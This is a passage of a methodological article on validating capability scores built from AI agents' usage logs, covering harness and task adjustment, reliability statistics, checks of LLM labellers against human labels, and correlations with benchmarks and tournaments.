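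None of these features uses clock time, although product logs usually record it. A slow run may well mean that the agent had difficulty, but it may also mean that the server was busy or the user took a long time to approve an edit. Timing features therefore need to separate the model's working time from waiting.

Labelling actions by fixed rules is cheaper. Badertdinov and Golubev wrote a program that recognises searches, file edits, test runs and similar operations in coding logs, and applied it to 143,209 trajectories. Two of their features seem to measure competence more closely than anything in the table above. One counts how often an agent immediately repeats a failed action. The other, the "unproductive tail", counts the actions after the agent's last successful edit or passing test. Fixed rules produce consistent labels, but they don't distinguish sensible searches from pointless ones.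 Other researchers try to grade the quality of each step directly, which is a separate problem.

### Adjusting for task and harness

Raw features such as run length can mislead, because a pattern that holds within each agent can reverse when agents are compared on the same tasks. Several studies found that coding agents take more steps when they fail. In one of them, *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025), failed runs were 12.6% to 82.5% longer, depending on the agent and benchmark. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) compared 19 agents on the same 500 tasks and also found that every agent's failed runs were longer. But on the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others didn't, the agents that succeeded took more steps, averaging 44.0 against 39.6 for those that failed.

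Hard tasks lead to both long runs and failures, which produces the first pattern. On any one task, the agents that succeed tend to be stronger, and in this set they also had longer runs. A log score that penalised long runs would therefore underrate the models that people use for hard tasks.

To remove such effects, Zhao and colleagues fitted a mixed-effects model to each feature:

yᵢ = μ + α_t + β_h + γ_m + eᵢ.

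Here yᵢ is the feature's value in run i, μ is a baseline, α_t is the effect of the kind of task, β_h is the effect of the harness, γ_m is the effect of the model and eᵢ is whatever remains. The task and harness effects are ordinary unknown numbers to estimate. The model effects are "random", which means that the method treats them as draws from a normal distribution centred on zero and pulls poorly measured ones towards it. The adjusted value is

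yᵢ(adjusted) = yᵢ − (α_t + β_h) + c̄,

where c̄ is the average of α_t + β_h over all runs. Adding it back keeps the feature's overall mean where it was.

Suppose web tasks raise the share of planning by six percentage points compared with coding tasks, half the runs are web tasks, and all runs use the same harness. Then c̄ is 3, and a coding run with 20% planning and a web run with 26% planning both have an adjusted share of 23%.

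The equation has to include γ_m even though the adjustment doesn't subtract it. Without it, if one model accounted for most of the runs in a harness, the estimate of β_h would include that model's effect, and the adjustment would then remove it. Zhao and colleagues dropped harnesses that had only ever run one model, because the harness's effect can't be separated from the model's in those cases.

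The adjustment has two weaknesses that matter for measuring capability. It corrects only for 12 broad kinds of task, so if one model's runs on software tasks come from a harder benchmark than another's, it doesn't remove that difference in difficulty. It also assumes that a harness adds the same amount to every model's score, which is often false. In Mehtiyev and Assunção's data, switching from the SWE-agent harness to OpenHands raised the share of tasks solved by 19.4 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and by 3.8 points for Claude 4 Sonnet. If those were the only two models, an additive correction would subtract the average gain, 11.6 points, from both and be wrong by 7.8 points for each.

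Changing the harness can change a model's score a lot, even when everything else stays fixed. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that in a small test of 15 customer-service tasks, GPT-4o's score ranged from 0.400 to 0.667 depending on one harness setting.

More logs don't solve this if they all come from the same harness. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, give a formula for how reliably an evaluation with n_T tasks and n_H harnesses ranks the underlying models:

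reliability = σ²_M / (σ²_M + σ²_MT/n_T + σ²_MH/n_H + σ²_e/(n_T n_H)).

Each σ² is a variance. σ²_M measures lasting differences between models, σ²_MT measures how much models' relative standing changes from task to task, σ²_MH measures how much it changes from harness to harness, and σ²_e covers all other variation. Adding tasks shrinks only the terms that contain n_T, so if there is only one harness and σ²_MH is as large as σ²_M, reliability can't exceed 0.5 however many tasks are added.

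Across nine agent benchmarks, Hardy and colleagues estimated reliabilities of 0.935 to 0.994 for ranking fixed combinations of model and harness, but only 0.148 to 0.841 for ranking models. On the worst benchmark, a set of web tasks, an unlimited number of tasks would raise the reliability for ranking models only from 0.148 to 0.153. These estimates are rough because each benchmark had only two or three harnesses. Still, a company with logs from a single product should probably claim only to have scored the model in that product.

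### Three tests of reliability

After the adjustment, Zhao and colleagues kept a feature only if it passed three tests. Each test uses either the average for each cell, meaning one model on one kind of task, or the individual runs that went into that average.

*Stability* asks whether a cell's average depends on a few odd runs. They split each cell's runs into two random halves, averaged each half, and correlated the two sets of averages across all cells. Half a sample is noisier than a whole one, so this correlation r is too low. The Spearman–Brown correction estimates what it would be for full samples:

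ρ_stab = 2r / (1 + r).

They averaged the result over ten random splits and required an average of at least 0.7, a conventional minimum in psychological testing. A value of 0.7 is equivalent to an uncorrected correlation of about 0.54.

*Consistency* measures whether models keep their relative positions when the task changes. It is the mean correlation, over every pair of tasks with at least four models in common, between the models' averages on one task and their averages on the other. The threshold is set at a modest 0.3 because human behaviour in different situations rarely correlates more strongly than that.

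*Discriminability* asks how much of the variation between runs comes from differences between models. The measure is the intraclass correlation:

ICC = σ²_model / (σ²_model + σ²_within),

where σ²_within is the variance among runs of the same model. They required at least 0.10.

This invented example has four models, two kinds of task and ten runs per cell. Each figure is a percentage of planning after the adjustment, averaged over five runs.

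| Model | Coding, half 1 | Coding, half 2 | Web, half 1 | Web, half 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 13 | 17 | 22 | 18 |
| B | 19 | 15 | 14 | 18 |
| C | 21 | 25 | 26 | 22 |
| D | 27 | 23 | 18 | 22 |

Across the eight cells, the two halves correlate at r = 0.55. The correction raises this to 2 × 0.55 / 1.55 = 0.71, which just passes. The consistency check compares the coding averages (15, 17, 23 and 25) with the web averages (20, 16, 24 and 20). These correlate at 0.51, which also passes, even though model D plans much more than model A in coding and the same amount on the web.

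For the ICC, suppose single runs of the same model have a standard deviation of 8 points, so σ²_within is 64. The four models' overall averages are 17.5, 16.5, 23.5 and 22.5, with a variance of 12.3. Some of that variance is chance, because each average comes from only 20 runs. Subtracting 64/20 = 3.2 leaves a σ²_model of 9.1. The ICC is then 9.1 / (9.1 + 64) = 0.12, and the feature passes all three tests.

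At an ICC of 0.12, a single run is very weak evidence of which model produced it, but an average over many runs is more reliable. The reliability of an average over k runs is k·ICC / (1 + (k − 1)·ICC), a general form of the same Spearman–Brown formula. At the minimum ICC of 0.10, reliability is 0.77 with thirty runs and 0.92 with a hundred. The formula assumes that runs are independent, but sessions from one heavy user often aren't.

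### Six traits and their relation to success

Of the 318 features, 179 were stable, 118 of those were also consistent across tasks, and 79 of those also discriminated between models. These 79 comprise 31 action features and 48 language features. The feature that separates models best, with an ICC of 0.49, is how often the agent writes "we". This is not a plausible measure of ability, so a feature can do well on these tests without measuring ability.

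Zhao and colleagues then ran a factor analysis, which finds groups of features that rise and fall together across models and replaces each group with one underlying score. The analysis found six factors, which they then named. A *planful* model writes what it will do next at almost every step. A *deliberate* one analyses what it has just seen before acting. The other four factors describe language. A *talkative* model writes full sentences instead of terse notes. A *responsible* one writes as if alongside the reader, using "we", "you" and "please". An *energetic* one narrates its own checks, with phrases like "Great" and "let me look". An *absolutist* one uses many words like "never" and "all".

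To test whether the factors depended on one kind of task, they repeated the whole analysis 12 times, leaving out a different kind each time. Planful and deliberate appeared almost unchanged in every repeat. Absolutist was much less stable, and had no counterpart when they left out dialogue tasks. It is also the trait on which the two Claude Opus 4.5 rows differ by three standard deviations. The stability of planful and deliberate is a little less impressive than it looks, because 20 of the 31 action features count planning or reasoning in some way, and features built from the same labels are bound to cluster.

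| Trait | Correlation with task success | Correlation with release date |
|---|---|---|
| Planful | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Deliberate | 0.06 | −0.24 |
| Talkative | 0.00 | −0.36 |
| Responsible | −0.31 | −0.68 |
| Energetic | −0.20 | −0.53 |
| Absolutist | −0.11 | −0.06 |

Only planfulness has a clear positive correlation with success, and at 0.38 the correlation accounts for about 14% of the differences between models. It is weak enough that GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, both from 2024, rank far above o3 and GPT-5.2 on planfulness. Nearly every OpenAI model scores below average. Part of the reason may be that OpenAI doesn't release its models' raw reasoning, so the logs omit any plans made there. This can't fully explain the low scores, because the company's two open-weight models, whose reasoning is visible, also score low.

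Zhao and colleagues conclude that planfulness "directly aids task success". The correlation of 0.38 between the two can't show this, because newer models are more planful and presumably also more successful. To calculate the correlation with release date held constant, we would also need the correlation between success and date, which they don't report. If that were 0.5, the correlation between planfulness and success would fall to 0.22. At 0.7 it would fall to 0.13, and at 0.9 to zero.

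The success measure also has problems. It is the plain average outcome of a model's trajectories, apparently those in the final sample, where successes and failures were balanced when possible. If one model succeeded in 80 of 100 runs and another in 30 of 100, both would enter the sample with 15 successes and 15 failures, and both would appear to succeed half the time. Differences remain only where a group was too small or too lopsided to balance. Zhao and colleagues also adjusted the traits, but not the success measure, for task and harness, so a model with runs on harder benchmarks looks worse. The true correlation could be well above or below 0.38. A better check would take each model's success rate from all the eligible runs and adjust it for the individual task.

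Badertdinov and Golubev provide cleaner evidence that reliable behaviour and capability can come apart. They found 60 pairs of agents that shared a harness and had success rates within one percentage point of each other on at least 50 shared tasks. Then they compared each pair on six measures, including the number of actions, the share spent exploring and the number of test runs. All 60 pairs differed clearly on at least two measures, and 58 on at least three. To see how often that happens by chance, they compared each agent with itself by splitting its repeated runs in half. Only 6.4% of these splits differed on two measures and 0.8% on three. (Agents with equal success rates may still solve different tasks, which this comparison doesn't control.)

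They also found that a profile of eight behavioural features identified the right agent among 111 in 85.1% of attempts, compared with 0.9% by chance. The test used different code repositories from those used to build the stored profiles. But features that identify an agent reliably don't necessarily measure its capability.

Some features do correlate with task success. Among Mehtiyev and Assunção's 19 agents, those that read more code before their first edit tended to solve more tasks (a rank correlation of 0.68), as did those that spent more of their steps on testing (0.50). But one agent solved 78% of the tasks with almost no testing. Many of the agents also share a model or a harness, so they amount to fewer than 19 independent cases. An analyst could start building a capability score from features like these, but the three reliability tests don't determine how to weight them.

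### Checking the labels against people

Every action feature in the traits study depends on GPT-OSS-120B recognising planning when it sees it. Zhao and colleagues checked this by having one person label 56 steps from eight trajectories. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is how often the two labellers agree and p_e is how often they would agree by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance gives 0. Over all ten kinds of action κ was 0.30, which is poor. It was 0.22 for planning and 0.14 for reasoning, the labels behind the two action traits. For evaluating it was slightly below zero. The person marked 13 steps as using memory and GPT-OSS-120B marked none.

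In the published counts, the person found planning in 11 steps and the model found it in 22. The κ of 0.22 implies that they both found it in only seven steps. If the person was right, the model caught 7 of the 11 cases of planning (a sensitivity of 64%) and correctly passed over 30 of the other 45 steps (a specificity of 67%).

Errors like these distort the averages in a predictable way. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) gives the formula for a labeller with sensitivity q₁ and specificity q₀. If the true share of some label is θ, the measured share will on average be

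p = θ·q₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀).

With the planning figures, a model that plans in 20% of its steps would score 39%, and one that plans in 40% would score 45%, so a true gap of 20 points shrinks to six. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows how to reverse the formula, using cases that people have labelled to estimate q₁ and q₀. Fifty-six steps are far too few for that, because with 7 cases caught out of 11, the true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from about 31% to 89%.

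If the labeller makes the same errors on every model, the gaps between scores shrink, but the models stay in order, and an average over thousands of steps can still be reliable. Errors that depend on how a model writes are more serious. Suppose GPT-OSS-120B labels a step as planning whenever an agent begins with "Let me first", but misses planning in terse notes. A wordy model would then get a high planning score in every harness and on every task. That score would easily pass the tests of stability, consistency and discriminability, because the error is as consistent as a real trait would be. Only a comparison with human labels, done separately for each model, can reveal the error.

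Gao and colleagues report much better agreement for the same labelling scheme. On 36 quotes, three newer models agreed with a person at κ = 0.66 to 0.79 for the ten kinds of action. Those quotes were already chosen, so the labellers only had to classify them, while Zhao and colleagues' labellers also had to decide which parts of a step were worth labelling. Much of the disagreement may have started there, though better models may also explain some of the difference. People also disagree about the finer labels. Agreement between two humans fell from 0.81 on the ten kinds of action to 0.44 on sub-actions and 0.27 on the most detailed level, so human labels are not a dependable standard for checking a score built on that last level.

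Checking labels with more models is not a good substitute for checking them with people. Badertdinov and Golubev compared their rules with a panel of six language models and found 82.4% agreement on the type of action, but models tend to make the same mistakes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten model judges, which made the ten equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. People also make mistakes, and *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that these carry over into any correction based on their labels. Errors by the single human labeller in the traits study may partly explain its low κ.

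A sound check would therefore use at least two people, working separately and without knowing which model produced a step or how the machine labelled it. If the machine chooses quotes as well as labels, they should too. The sample of steps should cover every model, or at least every model family, include extra examples of rare labels, and be large enough to compare sensitivity and specificity between families. If these differ much, the analyst can correct each family separately or drop the feature.

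She should also settle on the labelling model and prompt before she sees any correlation with a benchmark. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) studied how these choices affect conclusions drawn from machine-labelled text. Someone free to pick any model and prompt could reach a wrong statistical conclusion for 96.3% of the hypotheses. Restricting the choice to the top models reduced this only to 66.5%. As a precaution, she can label a sample again with a second model and recompute the scores, which takes little work. If the ranking of the scored models changes, the scores aren't ready to compare with anything.

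## Testing whether log scores agree with benchmark scores

Once the analyst has a reliable log score for each model, she can correlate these scores with scores on the benchmark she chose. Because nearly all capability scores rise together, she should arrange the correlations in a matrix like the one Campbell and Fiske proposed, with at least two abilities and two ways of measuring each.

### A matrix of two abilities and two methods

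The correlations below are invented for an imaginary company that has log scores for coding and for medical questions, and a benchmark for each. Reliabilities are in brackets.

| | Coding, logs | Medicine, logs | Coding, benchmark | Medicine, benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, logs | (0.80) | | | |
| Medicine, logs | 0.70 | (0.78) | | |
| Coding, benchmark | 0.72 | 0.54 | (0.95) | |
| Medicine, benchmark | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.58 | (0.92) |

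*Occupational Safety within Non-Routine Manufacturing Processes* (2025), an ergonomics study, lists Campbell and Fiske's rules for reading such a matrix. The reliabilities should be the highest figures, since a score should agree with itself better than with any other score. The correlations between two measures of the same ability should also be high, and should exceed the correlations where both the ability and the method differ. Here the same-ability correlations are 0.72 for coding and 0.66 for medicine, which are higher than the 0.54 and 0.50 found where both differ.

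The correlations between log and benchmark scores for the same ability should also exceed the correlations between different abilities measured by the same method, which are 0.70 for logs and 0.58 for benchmarks. Coding barely passes this test, but medicine fails because the medical log score correlates more strongly with the coding log score than with the medical benchmark score.

A likely cause is that both log scores come from the same harness, users and labelling model. Suppose the labelling model overrates wordy models, and this accounts for 20% of the variation in each log score. That bias would add 0.20 to the correlation between the two scores. If the same variation were random, the correlation would be 0.50 instead of 0.70, and medicine would pass. The reliabilities would not reveal this bias, because it is consistent. The analyst could relabel the medical sessions with a different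 model and see whether the correlation falls.

### How uncertain a correlation is

Benchmark scores bunch up near 0% and 100%, so equal gaps in score needn't be equal gaps in ability. Most studies therefore correlate ranks. With n models and no ties, Spearman's rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. If the logs put five models in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and the benchmark ranks the same models 2, 1, 3, 5, 4, the squared differences add up to 4 and ρ is 0.80. Kendall's τ, another common measure, is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. Here eight of the ten pairs agree, so τ is only 0.60. A τ from one study therefore can't be compared directly with a ρ from another.

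The standard way to compute a 95% confidence interval for a correlation r is to convert it to z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3) for n models. For 15 models and r = 0.80, z is 1.10 and its standard error is 0.29. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors and converting back gives an interval of about 0.49 to 0.93. A common adjustment for rank correlations widens it to 0.42 to 0.94. The company can be confident that the two scores agree somewhat, but not that they agree closely.

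*LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) also uses 15 models, and estimates the standard error of a rank correlation at about 0.27 when the true value is near zero. Fifteen models are therefore enough to distinguish strong agreement from little or none. The paper cites Perlitz and colleagues, who advise using at least ten models because correlations from smaller sets depend heavily on which models are included.

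These formulas assume that the models are independent, but models from the same family aren't. If the 15 models come from eight families and each family counts as one case, the interval for a correlation of 0.80 widens to about 0.22 to 0.96. That is close to a worst case, since models within a family do differ. The usual compromise is to resample by family, as Desai and colleagues did. The analyst draws eight families at random with replacement, keeps every model in them and recalculates the correlation. She repeats this thousands of times and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. With so few families, this interval tends to be too narrow, so the eight-case interval is a useful check.

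Resampling also helps compare cells in the matrix. With only 15 models, one can't tell whether a cell of 0.72 is really higher than a cell of 0.70. The analyst should calculate the difference between the two cells in every resample and look at the interval for that difference. The width of these intervals depends mainly on the number of models, so collecting more sessions won't narrow them much once the log scores are reliable.

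An analyst who compares a log score with every public benchmark and reports the best match is more likely to report a high correlation that arose by chance. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) ran a similar search, looking for the best single predictor of each of 132 benchmarks among the others. The median correlation with the best predictor was 0.97, which suggests that benchmarks are highly redundant. But some of the very high correlations across unrelated categories came from only five models, and the paper attributes them to the composition of the sample. With five models, an unrelated benchmark reaches a correlation of 0.97, positive or negative, about once in 160 tries, so a search through 130 unrelated benchmarks would more often than not find one.

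### Correcting for unreliability

Random error in either score lowers the correlation between them. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman showed how to estimate what the correlation would be without it:

r(corrected) = r(observed) / √(reliability of logs × reliability of benchmark).

If the observed correlation is 0.60 and the reliabilities are 0.7 and 0.9, the corrected correlation is 0.60/√0.63, or about 0.76. In that case, much of the apparent disagreement between the logs and the benchmark is due to noise.

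The correction doesn't make the evidence stronger, because it also widens the confidence interval. With 15 models, the interval for 0.60 is 0.13 to 0.85. Dividing both ends by √0.63 gives 0.16 to 1.07, although a correlation can't exceed 1. The result also depends on which reliability estimate is used. The split-half figure for logs from one product is usually high, but Hardy and colleagues found that scores can be very reliable for a combination of model and harness and much less so for the model alone. The corrected figure describes scores without measurement error, which nobody has, so a manager choosing an agent with the existing log scores should rely on the 0.60.

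The correction can only raise a correlation, so an analyst may be tempted to add it after a disappointing result. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compares models' descriptions of themselves with people's ratings of their behaviour and estimates the reliability of the ratings from random halves. It discloses that it added the corrected correlations during revision, outside its registered plan. For a log score, the analyst should choose the reliability estimate in advance and publish both the corrected and uncorrected correlations.

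### Release date and model size

Two scores can also agree because both follow the calendar. Suppose the logs and the benchmark correlate at 0.8, the logs correlate with release date at 0.7, and the benchmark correlates with it at 0.8. The partial correlation, which removes the part of each score that a straight line through release date predicts, is

(0.8 − 0.7 × 0.8) / √((1 − 0.7²)(1 − 0.8²)) = 0.24/0.43 ≈ 0.56.

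With 15 models, its interval is about 0.04 to 0.84. In this example, ranking models by release date would match the benchmark as well as the logs do. Release date alone accounts for 64% of the variation in benchmark scores, and adding the logs raises this to 75%.

However, newer models tend to score better partly because developers have made them more capable, so removing the date trend also removes some of the differences in ability that both scores are supposed to measure. The 0.56 may therefore understate how well the logs capture capability. The 0.8 is relevant for placing models from several years on one scale, but 0.56 is closer to what someone needs when choosing between models released in the same few months, since release dates don't help with that choice.

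*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a master's thesis by Ryan Kearns, removed the effect of model size in much the same way. Kearns took 4,395 open-weight models from a public leaderboard, with their scores on 19 sets of multiple-choice problems from BIG-Bench Hard. The problems include spotting sarcasm and keeping track of objects that people swap. For each set, Kearns fitted the curve

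score = c + (1 − c) σ(α(log N − β)),

where N is the model's number of parameters, a measure of its size, and c is the score from guessing. The logarithm of the size at which a model gets halfway from guessing to a perfect score is β, and α is how steeply scores rise. Size explained between 12% and 52% of the variation, depending on the problem set.

Kearns then subtracted each curve's prediction and correlated what was left. The mean rank correlation between problem sets fell from 0.64 to 0.48, and a few pairs became slightly negatively correlated. So model size accounts for some of the agreement, but a good deal remains. Some of the remainder may reflect progress over time, since developers have found ways to get better performance from models of a given size.

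Kearns also argues in the thesis that the dominant "general ability" in earlier studies is mostly a stand-in for size. A standard factor analysis of the data gave one factor that accounted for 72% of the variation the problem sets share. In Kearns's own model, which includes size and assumes a curved relationship between ability and score, the two largest factors accounted for 41% and 36%. Removing size but keeping the curve gave almost the same split, 41% and 37%. The curve, rather than size, therefore seems to have broken up the dominant factor.

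Kearns's model also predicted scores on a hidden problem set with an average squared error of 1.16, compared with 1.47 for an existing method and 3.56 for size alone. The difference between Kearns's model and the existing method was not statistically significant, and about 70% of it came from one problem set. The number of models is also less impressive than it looks, because many models on the leaderboard are slight variations on each other. An earlier study by Ilić and Gignac cut 3,862 of them to 591 by removing redundant ones.

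Companies rarely publish the size of their commercial models, so an analyst with logs from a commercial product will usually have to use release dates instead. She otherwise follows the same procedure, fitting each score against date and correlating the residuals. If both fits are straight lines, the result is the partial correlation above.

### Why a narrow range of models lowers agreement

Leaving out old or weak models has the opposite effect. The real differences between the remaining models are smaller, but the noise in their scores is as large as before, so the correlation falls. If the full correlation is r and the remaining models have a spread u times the original, selecting models by one of the scores changes the correlation to

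ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²).

Halving the spread lowers a correlation of 0.80 to about 0.55, even though neither score has become any worse.

Epoch AI gives examples of benchmarks that cover wide and narrow ranges of models. Its data on time horizons run from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and this wide range pushes correlations up. Fiction.liveBench, a test of understanding long stories, covers only models released since December 2024, so other benchmarks may well rank some of them differently.

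Narrowing the range of models can even reverse a correlation. *BenchScope* (2026) used the same leaderboard as Kearns to compare MATH, a set of competition problems, with MuSR, a test of reasoning about long narratives. Across all 4,576 models, the two correlate at about +0.5. Among the 3,502 models with a known size, the correlation is +0.32 after controlling for size. Among 111 models with 14 to 35 billion parameters, it is −0.68. That group is small for such a large leaderboard and seems to come from a selection of 188 better-known models, which may explain part of the reversal. Still, the correlation for the whole leaderboard could badly mislead someone choosing between mid-sized models.

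An analyst should state the range of models behind each correlation, and compare correlations only when they cover the same models.

### Games, simulations and forecasting tournaments

Games and tournaments fall between benchmarks and usage logs. Models have more freedom than in a test with fixed questions, but the organisers assign the tasks and know the results. If scores from these events didn't agree with benchmark scores, scores from ordinary use probably wouldn't either.

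In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) asked models to compare 30 technology projects on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, two at a time, and predict which would raise more money. The models made their forecasts in late 2025, while fundraising was still under way, so they couldn't have seen the outcome in training. Each model compared every pair in both orders, 870 comparisons in all, and the researchers ranked the projects by how often the model picked them. The best ranking, from Gemini 2.5 Pro, correlated at 0.74 with the money raised.

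Csaszar and colleagues then checked whether benchmark scores explained the forecasting results of 19 models. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many fields, accounted for 32% of the variation, LiveCodeBench for 9% and MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, for 4%. The equivalent correlations are 0.57 (approximate interval 0.15 to 0.81), 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.67) and 0.20 (−0.28 to 0.60). These intervals overlap far too much to support their conclusion that foresight depends more on deep reasoning than on knowledge or coding.

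Even the figure for Humanity's Last Exam is uncertain, because the 19 models come from only seven families. The GPT-5 models, except the smallest, ranked the projects similarly, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.97. Counting each family as one case would give an interval of −0.32 to 0.93.

On the other hand, the true agreement could be stronger than 0.57. When Csaszar and colleagues repeated the tournament with 26 other projects, the models' results correlated at only 0.54 with those from the first. If we take 0.54 as the tournament's reliability and treat the benchmark as perfectly reliable, correcting for measurement error raises the agreement from 0.57 to 0.77. The models also wrote an analysis before every choice, but the study scored only the choices, so we can't tell from it whether the analyses would have been a better guide to capability.

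*lmgame-Bench* (2025) had 13 models play six video games, including Tetris and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. It compared final scores in five of the games with scores on 20 benchmarks, using only eight models, and found that Sokoban scores correlated strongly with mathematics and coding scores. Its main text gives no uncertainty intervals for the correlations. With eight models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.74 to be statistically significant, and about five of the 100 game-benchmark correlations would reach that level by chance.

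It also predicted the ranking in each game from five groups of benchmarks. The fit was close for Sokoban (a correlation of 0.93) and poor for the number puzzle 2048 (0.25). But five predictors with unrestricted weights would on average explain 71% of the variation in eight random numbers, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.85. The study seems to limit its weights to zero or above, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

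The strongest results across several benchmarks come from duels. In *The Token Games* (Henniger and Poesia, 2026), 18 entrants wrote programming puzzles for each other. Two of the entrants were low-effort settings of models already in the contest. A model scored if it could solve its own puzzle and its opponent couldn't. Wins and losses in 918 duels determined each entrant's Elo rating, the kind used in chess. The intervals in this table are approximate and use the formula for independent models.

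| Benchmark | Models | Rank correlation with Elo | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI (abstract puzzles) | 13 | 0.84 | 0.54 to 0.95 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 17 | 0.77 | 0.46 to 0.91 |
| TextQuests (text adventures) | 14 | 0.77 | 0.40 to 0.92 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software tasks) | 14 | 0.72 | 0.31 to 0.90 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 14 | 0.69 | 0.25 to 0.89 |

This is good evidence that the duel ratings converge with benchmark scores, but no evidence that they measure a specific ability. The ratings agree about as well with text adventures as with science questions, so they probably reflect general ability. The correlations are also higher because the models range widely, from GPT-4o, released in 2024, to some of the best models of 2026. A narrower range should lower the correlation, and on Humanity's Last Exam it falls from 0.69 for all 14 models to 0.49 for the six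 highest-rated, though six models are too few to measure the size of the drop.

The low-effort entries show that elicitation can greatly change a model's rating. GPT-5.5 had a rating of 1,445 at its highest reasoning effort and 739 at low effort, while its GPQA Diamond score fell only from 93.5% to 91.0%. A log that mixes sessions at different effort settings could therefore disagree with a nearly saturated benchmark even if both are accurate.

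Henniger and Poesia also scored models separately on writing puzzles and solving them. Success at writing correlated most strongly with ARC-AGI (0.90), and success at solving with SWE-Bench Pro (0.80). Scoring the two roles separately is a small step towards scoring behaviour, although they still counted only who won each round.

Smaller comparisons provide almost no evidence either way. *LivingArena* (2026), a tournament in which models test each other's knowledge, reports a correlation of 0.31 with MMLU-Pro across six models, but the correlation would be 0.60 without DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Its correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, is 0.41 across ten models. In *Language Equality has a Price* (2026), results on multi-turn tasks in European languages agree with four other rankings at τ = 0.60, 0.40, 0.20 and 0.00. These rankings compare five models,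 which make only ten pairs, so reversing the order of one pair changes τ by 0.20. The paper calls the figures descriptive.

*RehearsalBench* (2026) is closer to a validation against real life. It tests how well models predict the effects of changes at companies, and compares its ranking of 12 models with their ranking on real changes. The two rankings correlated at 0.92, or 0.73 without two changes at US banks. The formula above gives an interval of about 0.73 to 0.98 for the first correlation and 0.27 to 0.92 for the second. The paper also tested two simpler ways to rank models. The Chatbot Arena text leaderboard, now called LMArena, put 60% of pairs in the right order, and price put 67%. Price is as easy to look up as release date, so an analyst should check that her log score does better than either price or release date.

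The largest of these tournaments ran on Game Arena, a platform where models play each other at ten games, including chess, poker and bargaining. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) rated 39 models from four companies on 147,015 matches. The ratings run from 78 to 424, and their 95% intervals average only about 14 points wide. Nine of the models also took part in The Token Games, and their rankings in the two tournaments have a correlation of 0.70. The interval for that correlation is wide, from 0.07 to 0.93, because it is based on only nine models, however many matches they played.

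The ratings use only wins, losses and draws, but Plomecka and colleagues also compared how much two models reasoned. In the first release of results, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had almost the same overall rating. Opus 5 won their board-game matches, apart from chess, and used 1.7 to 2.9 times as many reasoning tokens (the pieces of text a model generates) per turn as Sol. Sol won in poker and bargaining, where it used a little over twice as many as Opus 5. This difference in token use is visible only in the record of play, though results from one pair of models can't show that longer reasoning caused the wins.

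## Testing predictions on models and benchmarks left out

A correlation describes only the models used to compute it. If an analyst tries many ways of combining log features and keeps the one that best matches a benchmark, the match will look close even when the features contain no useful information. To show predictive validity, she has to forecast the results of models she left out of the fitting.

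*PACE* (Song, Sutawika and colleagues, 2026) shows how much larger prediction errors can be for models left out of the fitting. The paper predicts 14 models' scores on expensive agent benchmarks from their answers to cheap questions, selected from a pool of nearly 60,000. One standard method, the lasso, picks a small set of questions and gives each a weight. On the models used to fit it, its predictions missed the benchmark score by 0.51 percentage points on average. When Song and colleagues left out each model in turn and repeated the selection without it, the average error for the omitted model was 5.69 points, about eleven times as large. The rank correlation between predicted and actual scores fell from 0.99 to 0.46.

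With so many questions and so few models, a close fit is almost guaranteed. Even if no question were related to the agent benchmarks, perhaps a few hundred would correlate with one of them at 0.7 or more by chance. Usage logs have a milder form of the same problem. Zhao and colleagues started with 318 features and 80 models.

### Four ways to leave data out

| Left out of the fitting | Claim that a good forecast supports | Common leak |
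|---|---|---|
| Random models | The score works for other models like these | Near-copies of a model on both sides of the split |
| A whole model family | It works for a family it has never seen | Close relatives under another developer's name |
| Every model released after a cutoff date | It works for the next release | Choices made with later results in view |
| A benchmark or a kind of task | It works for work that nobody has scored yet | Closely related tasks among the predictors |

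A random split is the easiest test to pass because leaderboards often list one model several times, at different reasoning efforts. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) analysed one such leaderboard, with 421 entries. A random split can put a model at high effort in the training group and the same model at medium effort in the test group, so predicting the second score is close to looking it up.

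Leaving out whole families prevents this, though grouping models by developer may not be the best way to define a family. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* predicts missing benchmark scores from known ones. When it removed all other models from the target model's developer, the error did not clearly rise (p = 0.011 and 0.094 on two measures of error, against a threshold of 0.01). When it removed every model whose scores correlated with the target's at 0.95 or more, the error did rise (p < 0.001 and p = 0.004). Families probably matter more for logs than for benchmark scores, because models in the same family may share patterns of writing and tool use that have little to do with ability.

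Holding out all results after a cutoff date comes closest to how a company would use the score, since the next model is always newer than the data. The analyst has to estimate everything, including averages and corrections for the harness, using only data from before the cutoff.

A benchmark can be left out in two ways. In the weaker test, some models have already taken the benchmark, and the analyst predicts the other models' scores. In the stronger test, no model has taken it, so the analyst also needs a way to judge how hard it is, such as the ADeLe demand scales. Most studies that "hold out a benchmark" run the weaker test.

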